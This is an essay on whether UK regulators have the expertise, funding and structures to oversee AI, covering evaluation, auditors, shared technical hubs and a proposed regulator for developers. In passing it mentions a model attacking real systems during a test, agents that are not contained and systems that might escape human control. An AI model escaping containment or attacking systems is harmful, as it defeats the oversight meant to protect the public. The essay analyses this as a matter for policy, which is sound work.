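Reading an evaluation is easier than running one. Suppose a model failed all ten of its attempts to break into a simulated network. This is weak evidence that it can't break in, because a model that succeeds one time in four would still fail ten times in a row in about 6 per cent of such tests. Spotting such flaws takes some statistics and knowledge of how models usually fail, but not the ability to build the network. Whoever runs the evaluation needs that ability, and must also stop the model from attacking real systems during the test, which even UK AISI has failed to do.

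Subject specialists sometimes find faults that an AI expert would miss. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an example in February 2026. The UK's tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of those cases the person had not left permanently. Some may have flown out and come home across the Irish land border, and others may never have boarded their flight. A caseworker in Belfast could have predicted the border problem without knowing anything about AI.

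Some cyber and biology specialists need security clearance to see secret results. A cleared biologist who has read a worrying result cannot repeat it to an uncleared inspector, so she has to give the inspector an instruction that reveals nothing secret, such as which laboratories to visit first or which records to request.

A regulator needs far more inspectors than staff who run evaluations, because inspectors have to visit firms. Inspectors also need the least training in AI. They can learn a good deal without knowing how a model works, for example by asking a warehouse manager when the supplier last updated the software and what went wrong in the following week.

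### The minimum

A regulator's own staff need at least enough technical skill to ask the right questions, judge an outside expert's answers and recognise when they need help.

The MHRA, for example, might ask the maker of patient-sorting software how accurate it is. Suppose the maker tested it on 1,000 patients, 40 of them urgent, and its only mistakes were to give 20 of the urgent patients too low a priority. The maker could truthfully reply that the software was 98 per cent accurate, although it had missed half the urgent patients. Someone with the minimum skill would have asked how many urgent patients it missed.

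A regulator's staff can judge an expert's answer without repeating the expert's work. They should be able to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, what the expert assumed and who paid for the work. They can also ask a second expert to criticise the first expert's work, and follow the disagreement well enough to see what it depends on.

Recognising when to call for help is the hardest of these skills, because people who know little about a subject often do not realise what they are missing. Written triggers help. A regulator could require its staff to consult a specialist whenever:

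- a firm claims that a model cannot do something dangerous
- the conclusion depends on tests with safeguards off
- two testers disagree about the same model
- the harm would be impossible to reverse.

A regulator can test whether its staff have the minimum expertise. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* that several UK regulators already test their own AI tools by comparing output with reference answers and setting a pass mark. They could test staff in much the same way. A trainer might write a two-page AI evaluation with five deliberate faults, such as an outdated model version or a tiny sample, and ask 20 supervisors to find them. If most supervisors find only two, the regulator needs more training or more specialists.

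Three people who can interpret AI evaluations well are a reasonable minimum for a regulator that already has lawyers, inspectors and specialists in its own sector, and can borrow staff to run evaluations. A regulator with only one such person would lose this expertise if that person left. If each has a 25 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that all three leave is under 2 per cent. The 25 per cent is illustrative, and the decisions may not be independent, because a new AI company that is hiring quickly might recruit all three.

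### Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission

Regulators' evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 shows how unequal their resources are. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said the regulator employed around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He named the speed of change as Ofcom's biggest challenge, but thought it had the resources to keep up.

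Ofcom's sixty AI experts are a large team by the standard of three readers, but Ofcom estimates that it regulates about 150,000 online services. That would be one expert for every 2,500 services even if the experts did nothing else, though most services will never need one. The total also does not show what each expert knows. An engineer who understands how a video site chooses what to recommend may never have read a test of a model's hacking ability. Breeze said that Ofcom finds its work with UK AISI very helpful because Ofcom has no powers over the development of models. The two organisations overlap most on harms to society, the subject of one of the institute's units.

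The EHRC has a much smaller budget, yet it enforces equality law against employers and service providers of all kinds. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Stephenson said the figure had not changed since, and that she expected only a small increase for the coming year. Meanwhile the commission had taken on more work, including gender pay gap reporting.

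She described the freeze as a 35 per cent cut. On that basis, the commission would need about £26.3 million a year to buy what £17.1 million bought in 2012, which is £9.2 million more than it gets.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can already demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but it has too few people to do this often. Stephenson did not ask for stronger powers against discrimination. With more money, the commission would do more on AI in social security and criminal justice, where she thought there was less regulation. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its 2025 spending review, but Stephenson said nobody had done so with the EHRC.

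Like any head of a public body, she had an interest in asking for money. But her account of the budget is easy to check, and an unchanged budget buys less after more than a decade of inflation. It is harder to know how much AI harm the commission misses as a result, because finding out would require investigations it cannot afford.

William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office was more guarded, saying that his office could always do more with more money but had to choose the cases where it would have most effect. Its new power to require technical reports at the expense of the company under investigation should ease the pressure on its budget a little. The office will still need staff who can tell the outside experts who write them what to examine, and who can judge their reports.

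### The £10 million fund

The UK government's main offer to regulators that lacked AI skills was £10 million, announced in February 2024. The government said the money would "jumpstart" their capabilities by helping them develop research and practical tools. It was part of a package worth over £100 million, of which £80 million went to nine new AI research hubs. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, also promised to use its future spending on AI research to support regulators' skills.

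The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists 13 regulators that replied when ministers asked for their plans on AI, including the Bank of England, the Health and Safety Executive, the schools inspectorate and the exams regulator. An equal split of the £10 million would have given each about £769,000. The table shows how many staff-years (one person's work for one year) this would buy, using an assumed cost per person that includes salary, pension, equipment and office space.

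| Cost of one person for a year | Staff-years from the whole fund | Staff-years for each regulator | Posts for each regulator over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | 125 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| £100,000 | 100 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| £150,000 | 67 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| £250,000 | 40 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

If each person cost £100,000 a year, the fund could have paid for the minimum of three readers at every regulator for about two and a half years, or for 60 experts, the number Ofcom now has, for 20 months. Either would have been useful, but a regulator that hires people with one-off funding has to find their salaries elsewhere when the money runs out, or lose them just as they have learned the job.

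In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient". The committee counted 14 regulators and calculated that each one's share would equal about 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes this passage in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

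The comparison with Microsoft does not show how much a regulator needs, because the FCA can supervise a bank without spending as much as the bank does. The committee argued more convincingly that years of austerity had already left regulators without the resources for their existing work. It gave Ofcom as an example of a body taking on AI and a large new set of online safety duties at once. A regulator in that position may use new money to cover existing shortfalls. The EHRC's case supports the committee's argument, because restoring the value of its budget alone would cost nearly as much every year as the one-off fund offered all the regulators together.

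According to the law firm Wiggin, the committee wanted the next government to provide more funding and suggested that it consider a one-off or annual levy on industry. An annual levy would suit permanent posts better than a one-off grant. It could also be small, since three readers at each of 13 regulators, at £100,000 each, would cost £3.9 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of the Microsoft turnover in the committee's calculation. But Parliament would have to decide which companies should pay, and a levy on AI developers would be hard to collect from those with no business in the UK.

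It is hard to trace what the £10 million bought. Some later spending is easier to trace, though it is unclear whether it came from the same money. In September 2025 ministers announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* says this money is meant to streamline regulation and bring new products to market faster. The same announcement included £11 million for companies that develop tools to check AI systems.

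Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation are among the recipients of a £2.7m government fund for AI projects, which include AI-assisted analysis of accident reports and trials in nuclear waste management (Electronic Specifier, *£2.7m government fund to support streamlining AI*). The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum received £800,000 for an online library that will help innovators find the rules that apply to them (DRCF, 2025).

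These projects mostly help regulators to use AI or explain their rules. They may all be good projects, and faster analysis of accident reports could save lives, but a regulator could complete any of them without gaining anyone who can judge a developer's claim about hacking or pathogens. Ministers should therefore report spending on regulators' own AI tools separately from spending on regulators' ability to oversee other people's AI.

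### What financial regulators measure

Before a regulator hires specialists, it can ask the firms it supervises which AI systems they use. Most financial regulators had not done even this by the start of 2026. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) includes a survey of 130 central banks and other financial authorities worldwide, carried out between October 2025 and January 2026. About 120 answered a question on the data they collect.

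| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Discrimination or bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| AI systems that make markets move together | 5% | 37% | 57% |

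Few of the authorities surveyed collect data on the AI risks that worry them. Half put biased algorithms among the five biggest risks of AI in finance, yet only 5 per cent collect data on bias. AI-related cyber threats were named as a top risk by 57 per cent, but only 13 per cent collect data on them. The gap may have narrowed since the survey, which ended before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

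The figures are a poor guide to the UK because authorities chose whether to take part, 61 per cent of those that did were in emerging or developing economies, and only two were in North America. By November 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA had surveyed British firms about frontier AI, which put them ahead of most authorities.

A shortage of specialists explains only part of the result. A supervisor needs an AI expert to judge whether a bank's fraud system is secure, but a short questionnaire is enough to find out which banks use the same model. The survey does not show whether the 43 per cent with no plans to ask about AI use think it unimportant, lack the power to ask, or have nobody free to read the answers.

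In the same survey, 79 per cent of the authorities chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments as a priority for AI oversight. This tied with clearer guidance as their most common answer. Only 44 per cent of financial firms and 47 per cent of companies that sell AI to them chose it. Firms have some reason to prefer clear guidance to a more expert supervisor, but they would also suffer if a supervisor could not tell a carefully built system from a carelessly built one, since it might restrict both.

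### Hiring and independence

Regulators compete with developers and banks for a small number of AI specialists. In the Cambridge survey, 47 per cent of the financial authorities named a shortage of talent as an obstacle to their own use of AI, and 48 per cent named a lack of training. The figures do not cover obstacles to overseeing AI, but that work requires many of the same people.

A regulator can rarely match what AI developers pay. If a job pays £90,000 at the regulator and £250,000 at a developer (both figures are illustrative), a modest rise will persuade few candidates. The regulator could pay a market salary for one or two posts, but other staff may resent it. It may do better to recruit people who are not choosing mainly on salary, such as researchers who want to work on public safety or engineers who want a few years of unusual experience. It can also train its existing staff.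 An experienced bank supervisor can learn to read an AI evaluation much faster than an AI engineer can learn how banks fail. Training existing staff to run evaluations is harder, which is one reason for regulators to share the people who can.

Regulators can also gain technical skills through secondments. An engineer on loan from a developer knows which records the company keeps and which tests its staff distrust, but an engineer who will return there next year has a reason not to embarrass it. The regulator should keep the engineer away from cases that involve the employer or its close rivals, and limit the engineer's access to confidential files. It can avoid most of this problem by sending its own staff out instead, for example to UK AISI, where a supervisor can gain new skills in six months without forming commercial loyalties.

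Permanent staff may have conflicts of interest too. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised UK AISI for recruiting researchers from leading developers as well as universities. Recruits from developers may still own shares in their former employer. Someone with £500,000 of shares would lose £25,000 if a critical report reduced the share price by 5 per cent. A regulator should require its specialists to declare such holdings and either sell them or stay out of decisions about the company. It should also set a waiting period before they take a job with a company they have assessed. Strict rules will deter some good candidates, so the regulator must weigh the risk of bias against the risk of having nobody competent.

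American experts have similar concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 people with national security expertise between late April and mid-July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they worried that the US government's dependence on the AI industry for expertise left it open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They also thought the government could not verify developers' claims about their models. They blamed long underinvestment in testing and a lack of independent evaluation, which left officials to take those claims "on faith rather than measurement".

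The survey covers national security in one country, so it is only indirect evidence about a British medicines or workplace regulator. The respondents also considered speed and legal frameworks bigger obstacles to dealing with AI threats than lack of expertise. Still, their complaint about measurement applies to any regulator that sees only a developer's own results.

Relying on staff from industry is less dangerous for a regulator than relying on industry's evidence. A former OpenAI engineer who can run a new test may reach an independent view, but a career civil servant cannot if he has only the developer's report. Rules on shareholdings and secondments reduce bias, but the regulator also needs to run its own tests or get them from a body it trusts.

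### Regulators' own use of AI

AI tools can free some staff for this work. The four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum all test, develop or use generative AI, according to a review the forum published in June 2026. Lagonsin reports that the Competition and Markets Authority built an AI agent that goes through websites as a customer would and records misleading prices and other tricks. The authority has since opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to 100 more.

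The FCA tested language models on a similar task, checking how hard websites make it for customers to cancel a service or understand its terms. The models could do a large share of the work, but they sometimes misread pages, so people had to check the results.

The EHRC received more than 50,000 responses to a consultation, about 100 times as many as on an earlier draft. It used AI to group them by theme, and staff then reviewed them. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the work would otherwise have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds. Her estimate is plausible, since one person spending five minutes on each response would take about two and a half years to read 50,000. The commission faced public criticism for using AI, but Stephenson thought most of the critics were really objecting to the code of practice under consultation.

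Financial regulators have been slower to adopt AI than the firms they supervise. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 20 per cent of the authorities described their use of AI as advanced, compared with 40 per cent of firms, and 24 per cent of authorities used no general-purpose models. Supervisors who have never used such a model will find it harder to recognise when an answer that sounds certain is wrong.

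Using these tools can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it may need to question. OpenAI was the most common supplier, with 48 per cent of the authorities using its models. A regulator should not rely on a developer's model to assess that developer's answers, and should be able to keep working if it loses any one supplier. When the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models in June, any British regulator that relied on them would have lost access at the same time as the banks it supervised.

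The tools mostly save time on routine work, such as sorting documents and checking websites. A regulator can move some of those hours to AI oversight, but the extra time does not give staff expertise they lack, such as in virology. Testing the tools may do more to build missing skills. Lagonsin reports that testing can be slow, because staff have to write the questions and reference answers in advance. They also have to decide what counts as a correct answer and how many errors are acceptable, which is good practice for reading a developer's evaluation.

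## Where the expertise should sit

Regulators need their own staff to read AI evaluations, but someone else could run the tests, check developers' claims or give developers orders. A government can build full expertise in every regulator, have regulators share one technical authority, rely on outside auditors, or create a regulator for the companies that build frontier models.

| Test | Every regulator | Shared technical authority | Outside auditors | Regulator for developers |
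|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the sector | Strong | Weak, unless regulators lend it staff | Varies from firm to firm | Weak |
| Technical depth | Thin outside a few large bodies | Strong | Strong in a few firms, unproven in the rest | Strong, if it can hire or borrow testers |
| Speed | Quick with familiar firms, slow to build up | Quick, if regulators don't have to queue | Quick once someone has appointed them | Slow to set up, quicker afterwards |
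| Independence | Fairly good | Good, but it may need developers' goodwill | Poor when the developer pays | Good, if the law protects it |
| Cost | Highest | Low for each regulator | Mostly falls on firms | A new public body, perhaps paid for by a levy |
| Power to act | Over its own firms | None | None | Over developers |

These are rough judgements, and a government can combine the arrangements.

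### Expertise in every regulator

The technology industry has argued for leaving AI to the sector regulators. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK said that regulators are well placed to spot gaps because they understand the rules in their remits and how firms in their field apply the technology. She said the UK has more than 95 regulators.

The number of regulators is the main problem with giving each one its own testers. According to Mint's *AI oversight* (2026), UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. If each of the 13 regulators that published AI plans in 2024 hired only ten people who could run evaluations, they would need 130 in total, most of whom would spend their time repeating the same tests on the same models.

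Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who wants an AI law, thinks the present arrangement already fails. He writes in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that many regulators who know their fields but not AI "look like no competent regulator at all". This is too harsh about AI inside supervised firms. The FCA doesn't need to know much about language models to limit how much money a payments firm's AI agent may release. Holmes is closer to the truth about hacking and pathogens, where a regulator that cannot judge the evidence has little else to base its decisions on.

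Some sectors have no regulator for a government to put expertise into. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that healthcare is well regulated, so her staff can work with health regulators on AI. She described social security as less well regulated, and her commission has no equivalent partner there.

### A common hub

British officials have considered a shared adviser for years. ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* covers a 2020 official review, which concluded that existing regulators should adapt. The review also backed a plan to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation their statutory adviser, but ministers never gave the centre that status.

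The most detailed plan came two years later in *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), which the government's Office for AI commissioned from The Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI. Researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. Many of these regulators were at an early stage with AI. They had similar difficulties: too few skilled people, too little money, weak coordination, and managers who found it hard to change how their organisations worked.

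The interviewees wanted a common set of definitions and a map of where firms used AI and which risks nobody covered. They valued the existing forums but said these met only some of their needs, left out many regulators and lacked steady funding.

The Turing researchers proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. It would have trained regulators' staff, looked for gaps between remits, watched for new risks, built shared tools and helped regulators lend each other specialists. Membership would have been voluntary, with strong incentives to join, and the hub would have been based at a politically independent institution with a reputation in AI. The Turing was an obvious candidate to host it, so it had some interest in the proposal. But the researchers' description of the shortages matches what regulators told Parliament four years later.

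Ministers set up a small central team in the science department instead of the hub, then created the £10 million fund and UK AISI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that there was still no single body coordinating AI regulation. The hub might have prevented some of that confusion, but it would not have solved the problem of frontier models, because the researchers designed it before ChatGPT appeared and did not give it the task of testing such models.

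The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum does part of the hub's work for its four members. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) describes its joint teams, which study subjects such as algorithms and encryption and try to reach a common view. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the forum also asked the public and industry in mid-2026 what risks consumers would accept from AI agents and which tools could manage them.

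This is useful for consumer problems that involve more than one regulator. But the HSE, the MHRA and the PRA are not members, and the forum has no power over developers or its own members. IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector* reports that a House of Lords committee called it "a small step" soon after it began. The peers worried that it had no robust way to settle conflicts between regulators as their work grew. Elizabeth Denham, the outgoing information commissioner, wanted legal gateways for sharing information so that large companies could not play one regulator off against another.

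Australia has from the start given its new institute the job of advising regulators as well as testing models. UK AISI also helps regulators, and Ofcom values that help, but the British government created it mainly to test frontier models. When a new model arrives, an urgent test will usually come before a question from the energy regulator.

A government can avoid this by reserving staff. Suppose 13 regulators each send the institute two questions a month, and each question takes a specialist ten days. That makes 260 days of work a month, or about 13 full-time people. These illustrative figures suggest that a technical authority could serve every regulator with at most about an eighth of UK AISI's present technical staff. The Australian AISI, like the British one, works with developers by agreement, as ITPro's *Reports* (2026) notes, so it can tell regulators only what developers let it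 find out.

### The network security precedent

The UK has already tried sharing one technical authority among many regulators. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. They cover transport, energy, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure, plus some online services, and twelve regulators enforce them, according to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment*. These "competent authorities" include Ofgem for energy and the Civil Aviation Authority for aviation, and few of them had much experience with cyber attacks.

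The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supplied that experience. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so it sees secret information about attackers. It has no power to punish an operator.

In practice the work passes through several hands:

1. The regulations set a broad duty. An operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to its systems.
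2. The NCSC turns that duty into outcomes. Its Cyber Assessment Framework has four objectives: managing risk, protecting systems, detecting attacks and limiting the damage. Under these come 14 principles and a longer list of specific outcomes, with signs that show whether an organisation has achieved each one.
3. The sector regulator adapts the framework and decides which outcomes its operators must reach. A small airport may not need everything that a national electricity network needs.
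4. The operator assesses itself, and the regulator checks the result. The Civil Aviation Authority has airlines and airports hire an accredited cyber auditor to examine their answers.
5. The regulator acts on any failings. It can order improvements and, in the worst cases, fine the operator up to £17 million.

One outcome in the framework is that an organisation knows everything its essential systems depend on. An inspector from the drinking water regulator can ask for the list of these dependencies, pick a pump on the site and check whether its control software is on it. She needs some training for this, but not knowledge of how to hack the pump, because the NCSC's specialists have already decided that the list matters.

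The UK government described the Network and Information Systems Regulations in its first official review as outcomes-based, so that the rules could adapt as threats changed. They resemble the five AI principles in that respect, but unlike the principles, they are binding. In the *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022), ministers concluded that the rules were "largely working successfully" and should stay, though the government was judging its own law. The review also found that just over half of the operators had updated or strengthened their policies since 2018. Four years is a long time for the rest to have done neither, though some may already have had good policies.

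The sector regulators took time to learn the job. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2022 that several had published fuller guidance that year, which partly answered criticism of their first years. A similar scheme for AI would probably start just as unevenly, and models would change a great deal while the regulators learned.

It is hard to tell how many attacks the rules prevented. The NCSC recorded 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. This rise does not prove the rules failed, because attackers may have become more active and many victims were outside the rules' scope. The rules do not cover retail, for example, so Marks & Spencer had no duties under them when hackers stopped its online sales for weeks in 2025.

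Ministers want to close some of these gaps with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would extend regulation to data centres and companies that run other organisations' computer systems, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. Operators would have to warn both their regulator and the NCSC of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The existing duty mostly covers incidents that have already disrupted a service, so an intruder can remain in a network without anyone having to report it. Regulators could also recover more of their costs through fees, which would help them keep specialists.

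A framework for AI could work in much the same way. UK AISI might write an outcome such as "the organisation knows which AI models its essential work depends on and can detect a change in their behaviour". The MHRA would then decide what this means for software that sorts patients, and the HSE would decide what it means for a warehouse. Both could enforce it where an existing duty covered the danger.

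The network security rules are a good model for preparing banks, hospitals and power companies, but a poor one for deciding whether a developer should release a dangerous model. A water company is a British firm with pipes in the ground and a regulator that can fine it, whereas most frontier developers are foreign and no sector regulator supervises them. The NCSC can also study attacks without a software company's permission, while UK AISI needs a developer's consent to test a closed model before release. The bill's new power over critical suppliers depends on what happens to an essential service if the supplier fails, and a model that helps a criminal has not failed in that sense.

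### Outside auditors

An auditor could examine the developer directly, without waiting for a new public body. Regulators already use private experts this way when they order skilled-person reviews. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in British safeguards and suggests that the UK could earn money by exporting such checks.

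However, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Accountants must pass examinations and answer to a professional body that can strike them off, but AI auditors have no equivalent body or examinations that regulators can rely on. A bad audit may be worse than none because people will trust it.

A regulator can measure an auditor's skill without matching it. It could plant ten known weaknesses in a test system and count how many the auditor finds. Or it could appoint two auditors and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 12 weaknesses in a model, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all the weaknesses. Its 10 would therefore be about half of the total, making the total about 20. The two lists contain 16 different weaknesses, so about four would remain undiscovered.

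This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the auditors work independently and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both auditors bought the same set of hostile prompts, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would come out too low. The regulator should therefore ask how each auditor worked before it treats their agreement as reassuring.

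Payment causes a different problem, because auditors may be reluctant to fail a company that pays them. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million in 2000 from Enron, an American energy company it audited, and more than half of that was for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. An AI audit firm with five large customers would be in a worse position, since it might lose a fifth of its income by giving one of them a failing audit. Free audits would not solve this, because auditors can depend on a company for more than money. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face were unpaid, but they relied on OpenAI for computing and files.

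It would be better for a public body to choose the auditor, set the scope and pay for the audit from a levy on developers. The auditor would then want to please the public body, which has no product to sell. The public body should also change auditors from time to time, although each new auditor will need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Mint. An evaluator who sits with the engineers can see a model during training and ask questions the same day, which makes this the fastest form of outside checking. But the evaluator may come to share the engineers' view of what is normal, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

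Illinois passed an AI audit law in 2026. The amount of independent evidence a state gets from such a law depends on who picks the auditor, how much of the model the auditor may see, and whether the report goes to an official who can act on it. No auditor can stop a release. The British MPs therefore want evaluators to have meaningful access and a regulator to have the power to require evaluations, the Society for Computers & Law reports. They would also require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially, which matters because an audit done in spring may be nearly useless by autumn.

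### A regulator for AI developers

Not long ago, most official reviews opposed a new regulator. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still thought the sector-by-sector approach was right (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*). By the end of 2026, two parliamentary committees and a leading research institute wanted a new body, though they did not all want the same one.

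The narrowest proposal is in a 2025 chapter by Ritchie and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They want a flexible, principles-based regulator that oversees only the most advanced AI development, which would leave everyday uses to the bodies that know them. The regulator could be small, needing 80 specialists if it oversaw ten companies and assigned eight to each.

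The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made a similar case in July 2026. The regulator it proposed could require developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised UK AISI's technical ability but said its findings were disconnected from any regulatory action. If testers find that a model gives serious help with a pathogen, they can tell the developer and ministers, but nobody has a clear power to delay the release.

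The Joint Committee on Human Rights went much further in September, calling for one independent body for AI across the whole economy. The committee had taken over 70 written submissions and held ten public sessions, mostly about harms such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions that people cannot challenge. According to Mondaq, the proposed body would be able to test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, block a launch, withdraw a product from the market, issue binding codes and order remedies for individuals. The summary of the report in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) also includes a ban on very powerful systems that might escape human control.

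A single body responsible for all this would have to decide both whether a council's benefits software treats a claimant fairly and whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. These jobs need different people, and the benefits cases would far outnumber the others. A body with a queue of 20,000 complaints would find it hard to keep its best staff on a danger that has not yet happened.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed something closer to the Ada Lovelace Institute's idea. The proposed regulator could make developers prove their safety claims to independent evaluators, pause risky training, delay a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee is right to separate these tasks, because it is a political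 choice how much danger to tolerate in return for cheaper medicines or faster growth, and a virologist has no special authority to make it.

### What the existing regulators prefer

Computer Weekly reports that the regulators who gave evidence in February preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator, but Andrew Breeze of Ofcom and Stephenson both called the question a live debate. Breeze said that if such a body existed, he would want it to delegate to Ofcom on subjects Ofcom knew. Stephenson's first wish was for the government to fund existing regulators properly, including their work with each other. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

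Existing regulators have an interest in keeping their remits. They also spoke mainly about equality, privacy and online safety, where they have real powers, so their evidence is of little help in deciding who should assess what information a model can give about pathogens. None of the three regulators can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, according to Computer Weekly.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to medicines and pointed out that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, which affects everything and is regulated by the state mostly through its uses.

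The comparison with medicines is helpful up to a point. The MHRA licenses a drug for a stated illness on the evidence of trials. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, and a regulator could not approve it as safe for everything. It could only set limits on particular capabilities. But medicines also show how regulators can share the work. The MHRA checks the drug, and other bodies oversee the doctors who prescribe it and the hospitals that store it.

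This largely answers the objection that a single body would lack sector knowledge. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn that a central regulator might impose one approach on fields as different as healthcare and legal services. That is a strong objection to the Joint Committee's plan for one body to oversee AI in all these fields, but a weak one to a regulator that deals only with developers and a few dangerous capabilities. A developer's protection against theft of its model does not depend on whether the customer is a hospital or a solicitor.

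Some cases would still fall between two regulators. Breeze gave the example of a chatbot that might be a companion or a therapist. Ofcom may have the better claim to oversee it if it is a companion, and the MHRA if it offers treatment. The law could require the developers' regulator to name a lead within, say, ten working days, so that neither waits for the other.

### Testing and enforcement under one roof

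The Joint Committee would put UK AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit them for testing. The business committee would keep the institute separate from the new regulator. Separation matters because developers may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before their release and with drawing skilled people into government for less than companies pay. They also say its way of working is under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, likewise describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

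The network security rules support separating expert help from enforcement. Companies can ask the NCSC for help during an attack without risking a fine from it, whereas developers have been reluctant to open their models to the European AI Office because it can penalise them. The drawback of separation is the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about. The regulator may not hear about a dangerous result if UK AISI keeps a developer's confidences, but if UK AISI must pass on everything, developers will soon treat it as part of the regulator.

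Parliament could set a threshold that required UK AISI to report a finding only if it suggested serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a failure to contain an agent. UK AISI could keep ordinary weaknesses between itself and the developer while the developer fixed them. Developers would know the rule before they handed over a model. They might become more cautious about sharing, but a power to compel access would limit how much they could withhold.

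That power would not reach every model. The business committee notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A regulator could refuse to let an untested model on to the British market, which would hurt a company with many customers there. But the regulator would have had no leverage over Anthropic in the case of Mythos 5.1, which the company did not offer outside the United States. It could also do little about an open-weight model.

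### The debate in the United States

Americans disagree about whether to have a federal AI regulator. The US counterpart of UK AISI gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. Several heads of AI companies have asked for government oversight, and OpenAI has offered to report incidents in which its models misbehave, but President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reports that in late November Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator, criticised the government for hurrying AI along without safeguards. Trump had just said that he had agreed "joint guardrails" with China, without explaining what they were. Isabelle Freiling of the University of Utah told KSL that technology companies shouldn't write these rules, just as Exxon shouldn't write the rules for oil. Some technology leaders answer that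 nobody can sensibly regulate AI without fully understanding it, which nobody yet does. That is a fair argument against detailed rules, but also a reason to pay for more testing. The outcome matters in Britain because an American decision can determine whether British testers get access to a model.

### UK legislation in early December 2026

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the Joint Committee in October 2025 that the consultation had been delayed again and that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". No bill had appeared by October 2026, and the government did not announce one when the subject came up at the end of November.

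The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November. Ludlam and colleagues still described it as expected three days later, and it is not clear whether ministers have replied. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, has accused the government of lacking urgency. The business committee published its report on 18 November and wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Governments normally take two months to answer a select committee, so a reply to that report would be due in January 2027.

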